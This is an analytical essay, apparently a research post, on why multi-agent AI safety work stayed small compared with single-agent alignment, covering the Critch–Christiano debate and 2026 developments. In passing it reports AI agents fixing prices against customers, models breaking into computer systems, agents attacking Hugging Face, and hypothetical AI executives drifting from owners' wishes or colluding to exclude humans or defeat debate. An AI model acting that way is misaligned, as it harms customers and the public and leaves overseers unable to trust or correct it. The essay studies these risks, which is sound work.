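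The areas that involve many people are harder to check. Neither the conference count nor Arb Research's review has a category for computational social choice. Research that treats human feedback as a kind of voting has clearly grown, but Arb Research estimated that only 5 to 15 people work on the closest topic, whose values AI should follow. A fall of one point looks about right. The conference count gives no separate figure for work on accountability and probably puts most of it under ethics and fairness.

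Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to keep growing, because agents that play against each other create useful training problems, but doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded" without a change in how its researchers thought. That doubt has held up fairly well, since multi-agent safety is still a small topic. The growth prediction is difficult to test because the conference count doesn't separate this field from other work on capabilities, and many researchers interested in cooperation have moved to language-model agents. A neglect score of 0 for the whole field could therefore be right even if its safety problems remain neglected.

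## Why the work stayed smaller than single-agent alignment

Researchers may have had good reasons to put single-agent alignment first, but those reasons may not explain why multi-agent work stayed small. The debate over the reasons began with Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the follow-up post that scored research areas by helpfulness and neglect. Critch claimed that further alignment research generally does little to prevent human extinction, and Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments.

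### The case for alignment first

Christiano's comments amount to an argument with three premises:

1. An AI system that pursues something nobody wants is dangerous by itself if it is much more competent than people. Alignment research reduces the danger by giving developers more control over what their systems try to do.
2. Once a system reliably serves one person, the same techniques can make it serve a company or a government. AI systems that represent people can also take part in markets and democracies.
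3. The problems left over are mostly problems of institutions, and computer scientists aren't the best people to solve them.

If all three are true, a computer scientist who wants to reduce the risk from AI should usually work on alignment. Christiano still thought the remaining problems mattered. He called improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, and said he wasn't arguing for putting every hope in alignment.

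### Safer systems or earlier ones

Critch didn't dispute that a misaligned system could be dangerous, but doubted that more research would make released systems safer. In Critch's view, companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so faster progress mostly brings the release forward and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. (This exchange was about keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but Critch's post made the same complaint about alignment.)

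Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at 50 points and rise by 10 a year. With extra research, reliability rises by 15 a year instead.

| Rule for release | Without extra research | With extra research |
|---|---|---|
| Critch: reliability reaches 75 | After 2.5 years, with reliability 75 | After 1.7 years, with reliability 75 |
| Christiano: reliability and speed add up to 150 | After 2.5 years, with reliability 75 and speed 75 | After 2 years, with reliability 80 and speed 70 |

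Under Critch's rule, society loses ten months to the extra research and gains nothing. Under Christiano's rule, it loses six months, but the released system is slower and more reliable.

The history of RLHF gives each of them some support. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and therefore more useful as products. It made them less likely to offend people too, so the released products did improve. Nobody can observe what companies would have released without it. The claim that a single system can be dangerous has stronger support, since individual models broke into real computer systems in 2026 without help from other agents.

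### Serving a user and fitting into society

Critch objected mainly to Christiano's second premise, arguing that giving everyone a more powerful and loyal agent doesn't automatically make society healthier and may speed up a destructive competition. Critch wanted systems that also fit into society, which requires them to be transparent and recognisably fair to people other than their users. At the port, a booking system could serve its firm perfectly while rivals have no way to tell whether it is holding back. Letting rivals check would help the system fit in better without making it more loyal to the firm.

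*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* compares such competition to a group walking to a restaurant. Critch points out that talking the whole group out of going can be easier than keeping one member away. Similarly, changing the rules for a whole industry might be easier than persuading one company to hold back, though Critch considered both approaches valuable.

Christiano replied in 2021 that the pressure to abandon human values would be too weak to matter. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, but one spends more on people and reinvests 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, that owner's share of the economy falls by only about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (Christiano's own rough estimate was a half.)

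This calculation covers the cost of providing for people, but Critch also worried about the time spent consulting them. In Critch's scenario, a company's board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up to keep pace with rivals, whose boards are doing the same. All the boards would prefer to keep the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that an AI chief executive is misaligned if it drifts from what its owners want whenever they stop checking. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "aligned" means. If it includes doing what the owners want without supervision, alignment solves much more of the problem but is much harder to achieve.

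Carl Shulman, another participant in that discussion, argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments of the danger, and that the few most powerful governments could force companies to slow down. Critch was less confident, and estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century.

The evidence since then is mixed and comes mostly from simulations. Anthropic's simulated sellers, instructed to maximise their own profits, fixed prices, so their loyalty to their principals harmed customers. However, self-interested language models cooperated well in social dilemmas once they could sign perfectly enforced contracts, which suggests that AI systems could use familiar institutions. These experiments can't show whether real courts and regulators would keep up if AI systems did most of the work.

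### Who should work on institutions

Christiano expected most improvements to institutions to look nothing like AI research. Critch thought computer scientists had a particular role because their work affects what governments can reasonably demand. A company can easily dismiss a rule as impossible if the technology it requires is ten years away, but less easily if it is one year away.

Singapore AISI's ten principles for managing agents include traceable identity, for which researchers have already proposed several tools, and multi-agent stability, which is harder to turn into a rule. Google DeepMind wrote in June 2026 that no tools existed to predict, measure and monitor the sudden changes that can occur in large groups of agents.

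The same reasoning also supports alignment research. Nisan, a commenter on Critch's post, pointed out that better alignment techniques would make it easier to demand that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants. Alignment may also be needed for some of the tools Critch hoped for, such as an AI system that helps two people write a contract within limits set by a third.

If alignment succeeds, AI systems might do the remaining research themselves. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2021 that people could ask aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. Critch had already called it a terrible idea to leave questions of social choice to future AI, because people who haven't worked on the questions will be worse at judging the answers. This is a good reason to keep some people working on these questions, but it doesn't show how many are needed.

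Kosoy had also said that the choice between the two kinds of research depends on how fast each would progress by default, how hard each is, whether one has to wait for the other, and how bad life would be for everyone else if a small group controlled well-aligned AI. People who agree on all three of Christiano's premises could still disagree about these questions.

Even if the argument for alignment is right, it doesn't justify the size of the gap. Christiano was asking which work was more important, before considering how neglected each kind was. If every doubling of a field's staff brings the same amount of progress, the best division of staff is proportional to each field's importance. By that standard, having roughly 2% of safety staff work on multi-agent problems would be right only if the rest of AI safety were 49 times as important. Christiano's comments give no reason to think the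 ratio is that high.

### What the 2026 rise says about the causes

Attention to multi-agent safety rose in 2026, most visibly with the joint funding call in June and Anthropic's experiments in August. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) followed in November, but it is not an independent sign of interest, because its first two tracks share their names with priorities in the funding call. It is too early to tell whether the field's share of published papers will also rise, but we can still use the increase in attention to test six explanations for why the field had been small.

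| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| There were few groups of agents to study | Research grows as companies deploy agents, starting with teams that have one owner | Good |
| Single-agent problems were unsolved | Research grows once researchers have solved them | Poor |
| Companies had weak incentives | Companies study their own agents and neglect how these deal with other companies' agents | Fairly good |
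| Results were hard to measure | Better measures come before the growth | Weak |
| The relevant researchers were in other disciplines | Research grows when they move into AI safety | Unclear |
| Researchers feared helping deployment or collusion | Work on risks grows faster than work on cooperative skill | Partial |

The main reason the work stayed smaller is that there were few agents to study. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that advanced multi-agent systems were still rare or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. By June 2026, Rohin Shah, who directs research on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was telling the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that the mass-market arrival of agents had created a new class of risk. The funding call came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it. The year's most detailed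 findings also concerned agents that all belonged to one company, as we would expect if a lack of agents had held the work back.

Single-agent alignment also became a large field only after there were capable models to experiment on. Alignment researchers were writing about superintelligence long before anything like it existed, but they were few, and most safety papers at the main conferences date from 2024 or later.

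Hammond and colleagues also thought the work stayed small because even single agents were far from safe, which made the more complex multi-agent case look premature. This probably influenced people's choices. Shah, for instance, guessed in 2021 that technical researchers would have more impact by working on alignment, other things being equal. But it can't explain when multi-agent work grew, because single agents were still unsafe in 2026. Many researchers seem to have stopped waiting for single agents to be made safe, perhaps because companies had not waited either.

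### What companies stood to gain

Delaney and colleagues looked at how safety research might affect a company's reputation, its regulation and the usefulness of its products. It may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems fail together, unlike when a single system fails, so each company has less reason to prevent such failures and regulators find it harder to write rules. Joint testing could also raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets. The main incentive for companies to work on multi-agent safety is that customers want agents that work well with others.

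They predicted in 2024 that the subject would become more relevant to companies but that unclear blame might continue to hold research back. That was a reasonable forecast. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on Claude agents dealing with other Claude agents, where nobody else could take the blame and the results could improve its own products. DeepMind fits the forecast less well, because it already had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and has since published work on markets where agents have different owners. Still, its share of the $10 million is for outside researchers.

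### Measurement, disciplines and fear

The difficulty of scoring cooperation doesn't seem to be enough to explain why the work stayed small. The Melting Pot contest did reward teams for getting rid of strangers, but interpretability results are also hard to judge, and interpretability still became the largest safety topic at the conferences. Funding also arrived before good measures did, since Google DeepMind was still complaining about missing tools when it announced its funding call. Language models probably helped by making experiments with many agents cheaper to run.

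The division between disciplines explains the shortage of papers on the subject at AI conferences better than it explains the recent growth. According to Hammond and colleagues, many multi-agent risks need attention from researchers in several fields. Economists and lawyers have much of the relevant knowledge about contracts, auctions and liability, but they rarely publish at machine-learning conferences. Some, including Gillian Hadfield, have joined the work, but there is no clear sign that many more did so in 2026.

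Fear of doing harm is the hardest cause to assess. Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on cooperation might help machines collude and leave humans out. These risks could easily have put off cautious readers. But Critch also warned that alignment research could speed up deployment, and that field still grew enormously, so fear of doing harm can't explain the gap between the two fields.

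The fear of collusion is more specific to multi-agent work. It may help explain why the 2025 report and the 2026 call emphasize risks and monitoring more than the 2020 agenda did, but researchers could have changed their emphasis because they had seen agents misbehave.

### Other names for the same work

All these explanations assume that the field was small, but a rival view is that much of the work was done under other names. Hammond and colleagues note that more and more proposals for making AI safe involve several agents, even if nobody describes them that way. In debate, for example, two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a human judge decides between them. Delaney and colleagues classified debate under human feedback.

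Their search could also miss relevant work. It left out *Melting Pot 2.0* partly because the title contained none of the keywords. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the count, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the count had missed about half of the company's interpretability papers from the period. If the search could miss that much of a well-known field, its total of zero for multi-agent safety is weak evidence that there was no such work.

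The rival view is most convincing for problems that involve many people and one AI system. Research on combining raters' preferences directly addresses a question from the 2020 agendas, whatever it is called. Debate is different because both copies of the model work for the same principal, and the aim is to get reliable answers from that model. It still depends on multi-agent research in one respect, because it fails if the copies collude.

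Relabelling helps least with agents that belong to different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation traces the ideas behind the funding call to a 1986 work by Marvin Minsky, and game theorists have studied bargaining for even longer. Their theories are useful, but they can't predict how a haulage firm's language-model agent will behave when it meets a rival's. Researchers have had few chances to study such encounters, because most groups of agents in use in 2026 still worked for a single principal.
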